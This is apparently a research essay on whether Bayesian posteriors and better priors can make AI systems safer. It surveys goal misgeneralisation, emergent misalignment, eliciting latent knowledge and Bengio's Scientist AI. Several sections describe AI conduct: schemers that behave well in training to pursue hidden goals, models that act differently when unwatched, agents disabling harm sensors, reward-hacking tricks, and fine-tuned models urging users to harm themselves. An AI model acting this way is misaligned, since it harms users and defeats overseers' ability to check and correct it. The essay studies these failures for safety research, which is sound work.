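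Finding such a list is hard, though. Bengio and colleagues say approximating the set of theories selected by α is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. An ensemble roughly approximates this set, and a developer could use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts instead of the average. But if the true theory had 1% of the posterior probability, 100 independent draws from even a perfect posterior sampler would miss it 37% of the time.

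Premise 3 is therefore right about small random ensembles but too strong as a general claim. A rare hypothesis can usefully guide action if a directed search finds it and the prior gives it more weight than it gives the overcautious hypotheses that fit the data equally well. The search has to compare hypotheses by their prior probability and their fit to the data, but it doesn't need a full posterior over networks.

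## Failures in which the data fit both the right and the wrong rule

If a right rule and a wrong rule fit the training data equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, and more data of the same kind won't change them. A model that learns a wrong rule may rely on something that always accompanied the correct answer in training, or it may know the correct answer but report something else. It may also have a goal of its own and behave well in training because that serves the goal. Bayesian inference could help with some of these failures more than others.

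### An agent that learned to go right

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards.

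When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

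An agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so counting coins can hide the failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues ran a clearer test by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, had learned a different wrong rule. Its estimates were highest next to the wall and about the same with or without a coin in view.

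Skalse cited this agent in the LessWrong dispute as a reason to keep track of every plausible hypothesis. A system with a posterior over possible goals would keep both "get the coin" and "go right", and could detect that they lead to different actions when the coin is in the middle of the level. But if the prior gave "go right" a million times the weight of "get the coin", the system would be almost as confident as the ordinary agent. Langosco and colleagues did not sample a posterior, so the actual odds are unknown. They found that the behaviour was consistent across random seeds, so an ensemble of these agents would probably have given little warning.

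More varied training data can teach the agent the right rule without a posterior. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to go to the corner where the reward had been, and they kept doing so until the rewards in training were spread over quite a large area.

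### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

An agent that follows the wrong rule might still be uncertain when the right and wrong rules lead to different actions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this by letting a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. With each of five uncertainty measures based on its action probabilities, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help. But it mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. Asking for help at random times worked better than any of the five measures.

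To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-requesting policies directly on the test levels. One received the raw image and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal features and requested help less often when the coin was in view (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). This suggests that the features did not represent the coin.

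If the agent's features did not represent the coin, a Bayesian treatment of its last layer would not have helped, because every sample would have used the same features. A posterior over all the weights could include networks that do represent the coin, but only if the prior gave those networks enough probability. Trinh and colleagues tested single agents, so they did not measure whether agents trained from different seeds would respond differently to the coin.

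### Networks that diverge out of distribution

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured this kind of disagreement in detail in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a final classifier and the order of the training examples.

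Networks trained on this task often learn a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on HANS, a set of examples that includes many for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would get half of these examples right. The copies' accuracies were:

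| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Added prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary examples but very different accuracy on some of the others. An ensemble could therefore give a useful warning on sentences with the subject and object swapped. If each of five members independently had a 19% chance of being right, they would disagree about 65% of the time, although the majority would usually be wrong. On passive sentences, they would disagree only about 5% of the time. Disagreement between seeds therefore reveals some uses of the shortcut and misses others, and a developer who had not written the test would not know which uses it missed.

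*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work showing that the copies that did relatively well on these examples lie in different basins of the loss landscape from the copies that used the shortcut. An ensemble can therefore include both kinds, though not necessarily in the proportions the posterior would give them.

### Forcing networks to disagree

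Developers can also look for the alternative rules directly. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed a method, DivDis, for data that fit several rules. One test used labelled photographs in which every waterbird was in front of water and every land bird was in front of land. The method also used unlabelled photographs in which both kinds of bird appeared against both backgrounds.

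DivDis trains one network with two output layers, or heads. Both heads have to fit the labelled photographs, but an extra term in the loss pushes their predictions on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence. The term is the mutual information between the two heads' predictions, a and b:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose each of the two heads predicts "waterbird" for half of the unlabelled photographs. The mutual information I between their predictions is 1 bit if the heads always agree or always disagree, because each prediction then determines the other. I is zero if they agree on half of the photographs. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a second head that relies on the same feature as the first and gives the opposite answers. Rewarding independence encourages the heads to use different features, such as the bird and the background.

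A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the more accurate head. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of two networks | 34.8% |
| Ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

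The extra labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both of its members relied on the background. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the method did worse than an older one. When the researchers tuned each method for worst-group accuracy, it reached 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the older method.

DivDis does not sample the posterior. If the bird rule were 100 bits longer than the background rule, as in the earlier example, no feasible number of posterior draws would include it, but DivDis could still give it its own head. Lee and colleagues argue that when the data cannot separate two rules, a reasonable learner should spread its belief over both. Their argument supports Skalse's view that a safe system should keep track of the alternatives, but their method supports the sceptic, because it uses ordinary training with a modified loss.

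Its main limitation is that it needs unlabelled examples from the new situation and a few correct labels. A hospital can collect scans from a new machine before relying on a classifier, but examples of an unprecedented disaster aren't available in advance.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models can also learn a much broader rule than their developers intended. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The training data fit both "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general", and the model partly adopted the broader rule.

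*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and others presented the same code as material for a security course.

One explanation is that the model treats the training data as evidence about their author. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pretrained model assigns a prior probability of 1% to malicious authors and 0.01% to otherwise helpful authors who write insecure code. If both kinds of author are equally likely to produce the training data, the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of malice, however much insecure code the data contain. If the code is for a security course, a helpful author would write it too, so it is no longer evidence of malice.

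This fits the broader proposal in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a direct test in which removing a small set of persona-related directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding those directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

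In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to act out a persona showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing the content reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%.

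These accounts differ on what changes in the model, but in both, the representations learned in pretraining largely determine how far the misbehaviour spreads. The optimiser may matter less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule made behaviour on other topics much better without fitting the training data less well. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space. They also cite a finding by Soligo and others that, by measures of efficiency and stability, the broad solution is easier to reach than the narrow one.

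If the broad solution is more stable, meaning that small changes to the weights harm its fit less, it probably has more volume around it, and a posterior would then favour it too. An ensemble of copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would also inherit the preference. Adding data that distinguish the two rules is a more promising remedy. Wang and colleagues report that a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model.

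The evidence on repair is unsettled. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of benign examples also seemed to undo the misalignment at first, but the effect depended largely on differences in response length. Once the researchers removed those differences, further fine-tuning could make the models misaligned again. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment an open question because researchers have tested the explanations on different models and data.

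### Actual harm and recorded harm

In the CoinRun case, the agent seems not to have represented the coin. A more capable model might represent the right answer and still report something else. For example, developers might train a network to answer whether a diamond is still in a vault, using camera footage that people can interpret correctly. On this training footage, "report whether the diamond is there" and "report what a person watching the footage would believe" give the same answers. If a thief later puts a convincing picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the second rule gives the wrong answer even if the network has worked out what happened. Getting the network to follow the first rule is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

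In the LessWrong dispute, the sceptic was more worried about this failure than about spurious correlations. The sceptic thought very capable models might know about a danger and not report it, but did not expect them to cause a catastrophe by misunderstanding what people wanted.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* briefly analyzes a similar problem. It compares two theories that differ only in what an entry of "harm" in the data means. Under the first, it means that harm occurred, and under the second, that the recording process registered harm. As long as the recording works correctly, the theories predict exactly the same data, so their odds stay at the prior odds.

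Suppose the prior depends on description length, as in Bengio's proposal, and the wrong theory, "harm was recorded", is five bits shorter than the correct one. The odds are then 2⁵, or 32 to 1, in favour of the wrong theory. They would favour the correct theory by the same ratio if it were five bits shorter.

If the recording fails, the data count against the correct theory, as when harm occurs but a faulty sensor records none. If this record has a probability of 1% under the correct theory and 99% under the wrong one, the odds move by a factor of 99 towards the wrong theory. Odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the correct theory would become about 3 to 1 against it. The system has updated properly given the record it has, since that record was more probable under the wrong theory.

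The cautious harm bounds offer some protection before this happens. With odds of 32 to 1 against it, the correct theory still has about 3% of the posterior probability. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action that would disable the sensor and cause harm. The wrong theory gives a 0.1% chance of harm, because nothing would record it, and the correct theory gives 99%. The average, weighted by posterior probability, is about 3.1%, so a system that tolerated a 5% risk would allow the action. If the system instead used the highest harm estimate from any theory with at least 1% of the posterior probability, it would block the action.

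More generally, Bengio and colleagues show that as the system includes less and less probable theories, the probability that it keeps both of these theories approaches 1, as long as the recording has not failed. If the correct theory counts tampering with the record as a harm, the system could therefore try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

This protection depends on the first failure not happening by accident. In the example with the shorter wrong theory, one missed harm would raise the odds against the correct theory from 32 to 1 to about 3,200 to 1. Its probability would fall to 0.03%, so a system with a 1% cutoff would drop it. The guarantee would also no longer apply, because the records would no longer come from the process that the correct theory describes. Keeping theories this improbable would also bring back the overcautious ones.

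Training heads to disagree would not solve the problem by itself. DivDis might produce one head that predicts actual harm and another that predicts recorded harm, but someone would then have to label the cases where they differ. If those labels came from the faulty record, the developer would keep the wrong head.

The sceptic suggested a Bayesian approach that needs less compute: keep the large network fixed and apply Bayesian inference only to a small network that reads its internal activity and reports harm. The sceptic expected this to provide almost all the advantages of a full posterior. Another commenter recalled that a researcher had tried something similar on a large DeepMind language model in 2021 without improving on an ensemble, but gave no details. If the small network is trained only on cases that people understand, its training data still fit both reporting what is true and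 reporting what people would believe. The 2026 version of Bengio's proposal includes its own answer to this problem.

### Models that behave well to serve another goal

A model could also understand exactly what its developers want and behave well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Safety researchers call such a model a schemer. The CoinRun agent was not a schemer, because its wrong goal just happened to earn the same rewards as the right one, and nothing suggests that it was aware of being trained.

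If a schemer and a well-intentioned model give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same likelihood, so the posterior odds between them depend only on the prior. In the LessWrong dispute, the sceptic saw no reason why Bayesian inference would guarantee some non-schemers if an ensemble would not. Even if either method produced some well-intentioned models, the developers could not tell from the method which ones to trust.

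Disagreement is also harder to find here than with the waterbirds. A scheming model that could tell when developers were watching would answer differently from a well-intentioned model only on inputs the developers could not examine.

Skalse agreed that there was no good reason to expect a posterior over agents to give much weight to models that are not schemers, but replied that Bengio's proposal doesn't require one. Its world model only has to predict what will happen. Skalse thought such a model was unlikely to become a schemer unless developers trained it on a task that involves acting in the world, or trained it to model something that might itself be a schemer, such as a person. Skalse accepted that developers would need some further property, such as being able to interpret the model, to guarantee that it didn't become a schemer.

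Skalse used chess to show why separating the two might help. Learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well. Developers could train one network to predict the effects of moves, test its accuracy statistically, and use it to check that a separate chess-playing AI could not lose within a given number of moves. The player might have hidden weaknesses in positions it had never seen, but the model of the rules could still be reliable there.

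The sceptic doubted that this separation would hold in more capable systems. To reason well about the world, an AI has to choose which questions to pursue and how to pursue them, and the sceptic thought this would make it an agent, much as reasoning makes a person one. But the sceptic accepted that a non-agentic copy with the same abilities would remove most of the threat, since developers could use it to monitor the original.

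Skalse's exception for models of people matters because the most capable predictors today learn from large amounts of human writing. If Marks and colleagues are right, these models learn to simulate many kinds of character, presumably including some who deceive others. Predicting what a deceptive person would write doesn't require having that person's goals. But the insecure-code experiments show that a small amount of narrow training can make a model behave as if it had harmful goals. The reply is therefore stronger for a model trained only to predict than for one that developers later fine-tune into an assistant.

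## Universal priors and priors learned from people

When training data fit both a right rule and a wrong one, the prior determines which is favoured, so a better prior could prevent failures that averaging can't. Bengio's 2024 proposal would favour hypotheses that take few bits to describe. The network prior already favours simple functions, but a function that is simple for a network may not be short as a program, and neither kind of simplicity necessarily matches what people find plausible.

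In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Beth Barnes imagines a dog-breed classifier trained on photographs in which every husky is standing on snow, then used on photographs in which some huskies are standing on grass. Barnes expects that the network prior would not favour "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" over "an image with many white pixels in the bottom half". A prior over short programs might do even worse, because counting white pixels takes only a line or two of code, whereas recognising a wolf-like dog from raw pixels would take a very long program. But if the same program also had to explain a great deal of other data about dogs, it would already contain some way to recognise them, and the correct rule for huskies would need only a few more bits.

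### What universality guarantees

A prior P is *universal* if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c above zero such that

P(x) ≥ c Q(x)

for every possible sequence of data x. The constant may depend on Q but not on x. The best-known example is the Solomonoff prior, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes in terms of Turing machines, idealised computers that each run one fixed program. A machine with a description of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^−L, and the probability of a string is the total weight of the machines that print it. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. If a program of K bits computes Q, then c is roughly 2^−K. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will ever finish.

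Taking logarithms turns the definition into a statement about prediction:

−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + log₂(1/c)

The first term is the total logarithmic loss from predicting with P, and the second is the total loss from predicting with Q. If c is 2^−1000, P's total loss never exceeds Q's by more than 1,000 bits. Averaged over a billion predictions, that difference is negligible.

But the bound doesn't restrict where the errors occur. Suppose Q predicts every outcome correctly with certainty. P could still give a 99.9% probability to the wrong outcome 100 times, since each such mistake adds about 10 bits to its total loss. Those could be the 100 cases in which a mistake is disastrous. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, an essay on the theory of goal-directed hypotheses, also makes the point that a prior can be nearly optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for decisions if its rare errors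 are selected to do damage instead of occurring by chance.

The prior also depends on the choice of programming language. If translating between two languages takes 1,000 bits in either direction, the probabilities their priors assign to any one hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to about 2^1000. The odds between two hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to about 2^2000, if one language favours the first and the other favours the second. Enough data will make the two priors' predictions of similar data converge, but won't reduce their differences over rules that fit those data equally well.

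### Reasoners inside short programs

*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains and criticises the work of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The essay starts from his 2020 argument, in *Better priors as a safety problem*, that fitting a network to data uses the wrong universal prior, which wastes data and makes AI less safe.

The first premise is that a universal prior can explain data either directly, through a program that predicts the data, or indirectly, through a program that contains a better prior and uses that to predict. Christiano's example is a programming language in which every character must be repeated ten times. A program that takes 2,000 characters in an ordinary language takes 20,000 in this one. Alternatively, someone could first write an interpreter for the ordinary language. If the interpreter would normally take 900 characters, it takes 9,000 here, but the program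 it reads stays at 2,000, for a total of 11,000. With this interpreter, the indirect version is shorter whenever the original program has more than 1,000 characters. At 8 bits per character, saving 9,000 characters makes the indirect version 2^72,000 times as probable as the direct one.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a similar example with the language Python and draws a lesson for safety. If the wasteful language had security features that Python lacked, the shortest programs would not have those features, because they would all run through Python.

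One objection is that nobody would choose such a wasteful language. In the example, the saving grows with the length of the program, so any long enough program saves more bits than the interpreter takes up. With a sensible language, a better prior might save only a fixed number of bits, which might be fewer than the number needed to describe the prior.

Christiano answers this objection with his second premise, that "draw a random program" is a poor prior even in a good language, and that an intelligent reasoner could improve on it before seeing any evidence. For example, the reasoner could ignore worlds where it would not exist or where its actions would not matter.

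*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* offers rough guesses about the size of this advantage. It imagines beings in some other simple universe who try to influence decisions made with the Solomonoff prior. By ignoring all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and concentrating on the one decision in a thousand that is important, they could save about 30 to 40 bits. But the essay's guess for the length of a program specifying a universe that gives rise to such beings is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. By these figures, the indirect program would add more bits than it saves. The essay argues that this addition is relatively small, because any program that fits the observations behind an important decision would need about a million bytes anyway. But the indirect program has to save more bits than it adds, however long both programs are, so the argument needs larger savings from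 somewhere else.

The third premise is that the simplest good priors are goal-directed, because a program that works out how to predict well is trying to achieve something. One objection is that such a program must represent goals and plans as well as the world, so it should be longer than one that only predicts. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* replies that nobody knows how to prove this. If the data describe people, any good predictor already needs some account of goals and planning, so a goal-directed version might need few extra bits. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't show that the simplest predictors are goal-directed.

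Penalising slow programs might help. The *speed prior* adds a one-bit penalty each time the running time doubles, so a program that simulated a whole universe for 10⁶⁰ steps would get a large penalty of about 200 bits. But the same essay points out that a human brain does roughly the same amount of processing for each thing the person says, so a limit on computation per prediction would not rule out humanlike reasoning.

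The last premise is that such a reasoner may predict well only while somebody can check its predictions. Once nobody can, it might give whatever answer would look best to the people training it, as in the example of the diamond and the camera. Or it might predict well only because that serves some other goal, and stop when it no longer does. One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that never switches. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because a reasoner with a simple goal could work out for itself when to switch. This argument works only if the third premise is true.

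### Whether trained networks resemble this case

Unlike a random program, a network has a fixed number of weights and does a fixed amount of computation for each prediction, so it could not simulate the history of a universe to find the next word.

A uniform prior over programs of a fixed size still favors simpler rules. Suppose every program is exactly 100 bits long, and that one rule needs only 60 of those bits while another needs 70. The unused bits can take any value, so 2⁴⁰ programs compute the first rule and 2³⁰ compute the second. A program drawn uniformly at random is therefore about a thousand times as likely to compute the first rule as the second, the same ratio that weights of 2^−L would give. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that a network's weights act much like these programs, so fitting a network very roughly approximates Solomonoff's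 method. A comment on the post objects that training by small local steps is usually a completely different learning algorithm from updating the initial distribution on the data. Evidence on whether SGD samples from the posterior is mixed, and gives some support to both the argument and the objection.

A review posted below *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the danger doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff's method. On this view, any system is exposed if it favours simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations, and can reason well enough about which worlds would produce them. Today's networks may meet the first two conditions, but nobody has shown that training a network to predict is enough to make it meet the third.

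Christiano's first premise has a counterpart in language models. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes GPT-3 as the first large-scale demonstration of in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Such a model contains a second learner. How this learner generalises from a prompt depends on its own inductive bias, which may differ from that of the architecture and SGD. This is evidence that training can arrive at good predictions indirectly, but not that the second learner has goals.

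If Christiano is right, a perfect posterior under a crude universal prior would not be safe either, because much of its probability would be on the reasoners. His preferred solution is to give the outer system a prior so good that no program inside it could gain by using a better one.

### Learning the prior from people

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to do this. Suppose D is a large dataset of questions x with known answers y, and D* is a set of new questions that differ from those in D. For example, D might hold forecasts from past years and D* questions about the future. A person who had absorbed all of D could answer the questions in D* by judging what carries over, but D is far too large for anyone to read.

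The proposal therefore introduces Z, a text that describes the world, such as a few pages of background facts, rules of thumb and estimates. People judge how plausible Z is. They also predict the answers to individual questions on the assumption that Z is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so that a computer can make them millions of times. It then searches for the Z that maximises

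log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where f is the imitated human prediction and the sum runs over all the questions in D. This is the logarithm of Bayes' rule without the constant, with people supplying the prior and the likelihood. Finally, people use the best Z to answer a random sample of the questions in D*, and a network trained on their answers handles the rest.

In the husky example, Z is a set of instructions for labelling dogs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people give the instruction about wolf-like dogs a prior of 2^−20 and the one about white pixels a prior of 2^−60. Both fit every training photograph, so the first keeps its 40-bit advantage. People then look at the husky on grass, follow the instructions and label it correctly.

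In this proposal, people rather than a network generalise from D to D*. The last network only answers questions like those it was trained on. If the proposal worked, it would prevent errors that people would recognise as silly if they knew what the network had learned.

The method would not prevent very rare failures. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that trains on N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method only controls average quality and that developers would need something else to prevent such failures, but argued that it would at least give them a standard for judging which answers are good.

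### What people would have to judge

If Z were only a few pages long, the system could do no better than a person with good notes. For the system to match an ordinary network trained on D, Z would have to hold everything useful that the network learned. Christiano suggested that Z could be as large as a library, and that AI systems could debate what it implies, citing only the relevant passages to a human judge.

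*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes this as fairly plausible for answering a single question, which might depend on only a small part of Z. Judging the plausibility of Z as a whole is much harder. If Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true, it can be tiny even for an excellent Z. For example, if Z contains a thousand independent statements, each 99% likely, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.004%. Real statements are not independent, so Prior(Z) also depends on how they are related, and nobody can keep track of those relationships across a whole library of statements.

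Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger had looked for a way to build the overall probability from judgements about a few statements at a time. One hope was that each statement might depend on only a few others. As a counterexample, Irving imagined a network that generates the statements in Z and can change one into another by tiny steps, from "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" to "ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence along the way is closely related to its neighbours, with no natural point where the relation ends.

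Another hope was that the probabilities of small groups of statements would determine the probability of the whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that this can fail. In a similar example, the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Each has probability 1/2, each pair is true together with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with probability 1/4. If the third statement becomes "the roll is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but the three can never all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore cite accurate figures about pairs to support a false claim about the whole.

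Barnes raises the separate problem that words may be a poor way to express what a network has learned. Explaining how to recognise a dog breed is harder than showing examples, and a person might be unable to use instructions about how proteins fold. Z could instead be a network with written notes on what its parts do. People would have to check that the notes were true, since a snow detector labelled "husky detector" would fit the training photographs just as well.

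Christiano later came to think that Z would have to look much like the weights of an ordinary network, and Irving considered this a likely endpoint. In that case, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out, the proposal may turn into the separate problem of interpreting networks. According to the same essay, the proposal would probably not deal with hidden goals either, because a network trained to imitate human answers could do so in pursuit of a different goal.

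It is also unclear whether the search would find a good Z, because text has no gradient to follow. Language models now make such a search more practical. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes a method in which one model reads examples, responses and rewards, proposes better instructions for another model, and keeps those that score best. Any strategy learned this way should then be readable in plain English, including tricks for earning undeserved reward. According to the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme, deleting the descriptions of unwanted behaviour made the model better aligned and preserved its legitimate gains. The method resembles the search for Z, but it scores instructions by reward, and no human judges how plausible they are.

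The models that propose the text also have a strong prior from pretraining. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), researchers asked language models to propose hypotheses about real data, with and without labelled examples. Across five datasets, removing the examples did little harm and sometimes improved the hypotheses. The data were still useful for choosing among hypotheses. A search that relied on such models could therefore easily find a Z close to common human ideas, but might miss one that the data supported but that was unlikely under the pretrained model's prior.

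### Priors transferred to networks

Researchers have had more success with priors that they can write down exactly. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) started with a Bayesian model of formal languages, sets of strings defined by a rule. One language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model builds each rule from a small, carefully chosen set of basic operations and gives higher probability to rules that need fewer operations, so its prior favors short descriptions.

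To transfer this prior to a network, they sampled many languages from the prior. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some sentences and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. After many rounds, the starting weights encoded the prior, and the network could learn a new language by ordinary training.

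On 56 formal languages held out from this process, the network needed about as few examples as a Bayesian learner, while an identical network without the transferred prior needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days per language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. The table shows perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

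| English training data | Standard network | With transferred prior |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, largest network | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half, largest network | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 1/32, small network | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The prior hardly mattered when data were plentiful and the test sentences resembled them. McCoy and Griffiths therefore also tested grammar that rarely appears in ordinary conversation, checking whether each network gave the grammatical version of a sentence a higher probability. The network with the transferred prior did slightly better on all four sets of sentences. In two sets, much of the gain came from recursion, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without the recursion examples, the network with the prior scored 0.733 against 0.732 for the one without it on one set, and 0.721 against 0.712 on the other. Repetition was a basic operation in the Bayesian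 model, so the prior mostly helped the network generalise to unusual sentences whose structure matched the prior's.

Pretraining also changes a network's inductive bias, but as a by-product of giving it knowledge that may help with a later task. McCoy and Griffiths instead chose the prior first and optimised the network to learn in accordance with it. They found that ordinary pretraining on the same formal languages did not work well for this purpose. The difference matters for safety because, as the insecure-code experiments show, pretraining gives a model a strong prior that nobody chose about what kind of author writes bad code.

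A third approach is to train a network on synthetic tasks and then freeze its weights, so that it learns each new task from context. The prior-data fitted networks that Hülskamp and colleagues studied work this way. *Learning to Learn a Language* describes a network trained only on artificial sequences that share some statistical properties with text but none of its words or grammar, so it has to infer everything it knows about a language from context. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Grau-Moya and others, who trained transformers on the output of random programs to approximate the Solomonoff prior. A network that did this well enough would presumably also reproduce that prior's flaws, including any that Christiano's argument correctly identifies.

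Transferring a Bayesian model and training on synthetic tasks both require a prior that a computer can sample from. McCoy and Griffiths could generate as many formal languages as they needed. Nobody can yet generate worlds in proportion to how plausible a thoughtful person would find them, so under Christiano's proposal people have to judge one description at a time.

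## The Scientist AI proposal and its two priors

Christiano's plan relies on people to judge which descriptions of the world are plausible. Bengio has instead kept a prior that favours short descriptions and changed the training data and rules. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio leads, is the fullest attempt so far to use a Bayesian posterior for AI safety. It describes the core of Scientist AI, a planned system that Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing.

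That core is the Predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05. The Predictor has a single setting of its weights, so it is not a Bayesian neural network. Its posterior is over causal models of the world, and determines the probabilities that the network should learn to give. The training loss would be zero only if every probability the network gave matched the posterior's.

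### Recording who said what

Language models learn from text in which facts, mistakes and lies can look alike. Scientist AI's developers would first rewrite this text, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would remain as plain facts. Everything else would become a report of who said what, and when. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but the report that he wrote it is true.

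The Predictor has to estimate whether X is true from the statement "source S asserted X". Suppose X starts with a probability of 50%, and S would assert it with probability 90% if it were true and 30% if it were false. S's assertion raises the probability of X to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If S would assert X whether or not it were true, the probability stays at 50%. A thousand websites that merely copied S would not raise the probability further, provided the Predictor inferred that they had copied it. An ordinary language model trained on those websites would become more likely to repeat the claim.

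There are too many unknowns to consider them all, so a second network, the Explainer, proposes a few that matter for each question. For example, to predict whether a drug will harm a patient, it might propose the unknown "this drug damages the liver". If the Predictor gives liver damage a probability of 20%, and gives harm a probability of 50% with liver damage and 1% without it, the overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 11%. Whenever someone has asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the unknowns. This trains the Predictor to judge whether claims are true in fields where the data contain mostly opinions.

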